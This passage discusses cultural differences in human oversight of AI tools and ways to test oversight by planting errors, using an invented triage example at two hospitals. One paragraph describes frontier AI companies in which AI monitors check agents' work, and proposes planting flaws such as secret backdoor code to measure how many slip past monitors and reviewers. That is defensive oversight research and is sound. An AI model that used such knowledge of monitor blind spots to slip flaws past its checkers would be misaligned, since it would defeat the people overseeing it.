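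The interviews showed the same pattern. Europeans emphasised audits and compliance with rules, while Southeast Asians put more weight on contact with people. A designer might conclude that European overseers need better explanations and Southeast Asian overseers need more human contact.

Designing oversight differently for different cultures would go too far on the evidence from Mejri and Skhiri, who measured trust but did not count errors. A feature that makes people trust an AI more can make oversight worse if the AI is wrong. Their measure of human involvement also combined the power to override the AI with social cues in the conversation, so it is unclear which mattered more in ASEAN.

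The regional differences are also uncertain. The paper's main results include no significance test for them. If the coefficients were simple correlations, the p-value would be about 0.09 for the difference in understandable recommendations and about 0.13 for the difference in human involvement. Respondents were volunteers who already worked around AI, and each region contains very different countries. France scores 68 on Hofstede's power distance index and Thailand scores 64, so even a reliable difference between the EU and ASEAN would be weak evidence about the effect of power distance.

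### Three policies

An organisation that operates in several countries could use one oversight design everywhere, choose a design for each country, or adjust the design for each team based on what it measures there.

A single design costs less to build and test, is easier to explain to regulators, and gives every overseer the same powers. It also fits the finding that most differences in values lie within countries rather than between them. Some improvements may help everyone. In Chien's experiment, for example, when conflicts were highlighted on the map, countries no longer differed significantly in how many routes students accepted. But the makers of a single design will probably test it where they work, and may not notice that nurses elsewhere never press the red "Disagree" button.

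Choosing an oversight design by country makes most sense before an organisation has its own data. A hospital group opening in Malaysia, for example, can ask local staff whether nurses there correct doctors in front of patients. Some differences also exist at the country level, such as language, employment law and whether a regulator requires a written reason for each override. Power distance scores are a much weaker basis for the choice because they don't show whether staff miss errors or hide them.

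An organisation that adjusts oversight to each team doesn't have to guess from nationality. It plants errors, compares first judgements with final decisions, tracks what happens to reports, and then chooses a remedy for the problem it finds. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) contrasts this kind of testing with checklists, which might cover whether the overseer is trained and whether the system has a stop button. A team could tick every box and still miss most errors. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls arrangements that only look like control "fictional human oversight".

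Testing of this kind is spreading beyond hospitals and airports. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes it for the companies that build the most advanced AI, where AI monitors already do most of the checking of AI agents' work and pass suspicious cases to people. The companies would plant flaws, such as code that opens a secret way into a system, and measure the share missed by both the monitors and the human reviewers.

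Measuring catch rates also has drawbacks. If a small team catches 12 of 20 planted errors, its catch rate is 60%, but the 95% margin of error is about 21 percentage points. With 100 planted errors, the margin falls to about 10 points, but a small team needs much longer to get through that many. Managers who act on every rise and fall would often be reacting to chance. Overseers may also dislike the surveillance, especially those who most fear their bosses.

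It seems best to give every overseer the same power to override the AI and the same protection for using it, while adapting the wording and training to each place. An employer should not give a nurse less authority because her country has a high power distance score. The first version of the wording and training can draw on local knowledge, but later versions should depend more on a team's own results than on its country.

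#### Does tailoring stereotype people?

A hospital that sends only its Filipino nurses to assertiveness training implies to them and their colleagues that they are timid. It will also usually be wrong about the individual nurse. In the earlier example where country accounts for 20% of the variation in deference, 82 of every 100 people trained because of their nationality would be outside the world's most deferential tenth. Very deferential people from other countries would get no training.

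Stereotyping people as unwilling to speak up can also make them less likely to do so. A doctor who is told that nurses from a certain country don't speak up may stop asking them, and then take their silence as confirmation.

These are good reasons not to assign people to different training or permissions by nationality, but an organization can still offer everyone several ways to object, such as a button, a private message or a conversation. A nurse who finds a private message easier can then use it without anyone having to predict her preference.

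#### Does a single design export one culture's manners?

The opposite complaint is that a "neutral" design usually reflects the habits of the people who made it. Suppose an American company's training video shows a nurse telling a consultant in front of a patient that he is wrong to trust the tool. Staff at a Japanese hospital may find this insulting and conclude that good oversight requires rudeness. A public ranking of nurses by number of overrides could have the same effect.

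The complaint is right about manners, but a hospital can standardise what a warning must achieve and let nurses choose how to give it. The recipient must learn which patient is at risk, what level the nurse wants and why, and must answer within a fixed time. The nurse may send the message privately, ask an older colleague to deliver it or apologise first, which does no harm if the content arrives in time.

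Local customs sometimes interfere with oversight. If custom requires a nurse to wait for a consultant to finish a ten-minute conversation, that is too long for a patient having a heart attack. The hospital should then require an interruption, and could use an alarm to keep it polite.

### One triage tool in two hospitals

Suppose a hospital group uses the same triage tool at Harbour Hospital and Hill Hospital. All the figures that follow are invented.

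Each hospital has 40 nurses, and each nurse reviews 50 past cases in which doctors later established the right level. The tool's recommendation is wrong in 10 of these cases. Nurses first enter their own level, then see the tool's recommendation, then decide. All nurses read a notice that gives the tool's accuracy. For half of the nurses, chosen at random, the notice also includes a message from the hospital's senior emergency doctor: "I trust this tool and use it myself."

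*Liability and Standard of Care in AI-Driven Psychiatric Practice* notes that people tend to over-rely on automated outputs when an institution endorses them, which is why the doctor's message matters. Everyone already knows how accurate the tool is, so her opinion should add little information, and most of its effect should come from her standing.

| Invented results | Harbour, no endorsement | Harbour, endorsed | Hill, no endorsement | Hill, endorsed |
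|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Own first level was right when the tool was wrong** | 75% | 75% | 48% | 48% |
| **Wrong recommendations overridden** | 72% | 50% | 46% | 45% |
| **Right recommendations overridden** | 10% | 3% | 12% | 12% |

At Harbour, the nurses recognise three-quarters of the errors, but they let far more pass once the senior doctor has praised the tool. They also override fewer correct recommendations. In signal detection terms, their sensitivity, d′, is about 1.9 with or without the endorsement, while their criterion, c, rises from about 0.35 to 0.94. So the nurses can still tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones, but they need stronger evidence before they contradict the tool.

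More practice at spotting errors would not help the nurses. The senior doctor should stop praising the tool in general terms, or say that she overrides it herself and expects the nurses to do the same. The hospital could also use the nurse's own level by default and not show individual overrides to the nurse's superiors unless patient safety requires a review.

At Hill, the endorsement makes almost no difference. When the tool is wrong, the nurses' own first judgements are also wrong about half the time, and their d′ is only about 1.1. Inviting them to speak up won't help much, because they often don't know the tool is wrong. They need practice on cases where the tool is wrong, more time with each patient, or an experienced colleague at the desk.

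Other results would call for other remedies:

| Result | Likely explanation | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| **First judgements are right, but nurses override few errors even without the endorsement** | They defer to the tool, or overriding takes too much effort | Make accepting and rejecting equally easy, and remove any need for permission |
| **The endorsement reduces overrides of right recommendations only** | It reassures nurses without hiding errors | Leave it in place |
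| **The endorsement increases overrides of all kinds** | Nurses distrust the doctor or the management | Find out why before promoting the tool further |
| **Nurses override most errors but report few in daily work** | They fear reporting or think it is pointless | Offer confidential reporting and publish what each report changed |

With 20 nurses in each group, each percentage for wrong recommendations is based on 200 decisions. Harbour's drop of 22 points is well outside the margin of error, which would be about 9 points if the decisions were independent. The true margin is wider because decisions by the same nurse tend to be similar. The catch rates are probably higher than in daily work, because the nurses see an error in every fifth case and people find more targets when targets seem common, as Becker and colleagues found with letters. The group should repeat the test with a few planted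 cases scattered through ordinary shifts.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) suggests comparing how often overseers override the machine with how often it is wrong, as a simpler check for the months in between. An overseer who never overrides a tool with a known error rate is not really reviewing it. The comparison is only a warning sign, because it can't show whether overseers override the right cases.

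Suppose Harbour is in Copenhagen and Hill is in Kuala Lumpur. A manager who chose training by country would have sent the Malaysian nurses to assertiveness training and given the Danish nurses more practice at spotting errors, even though each group needed the training the other received.
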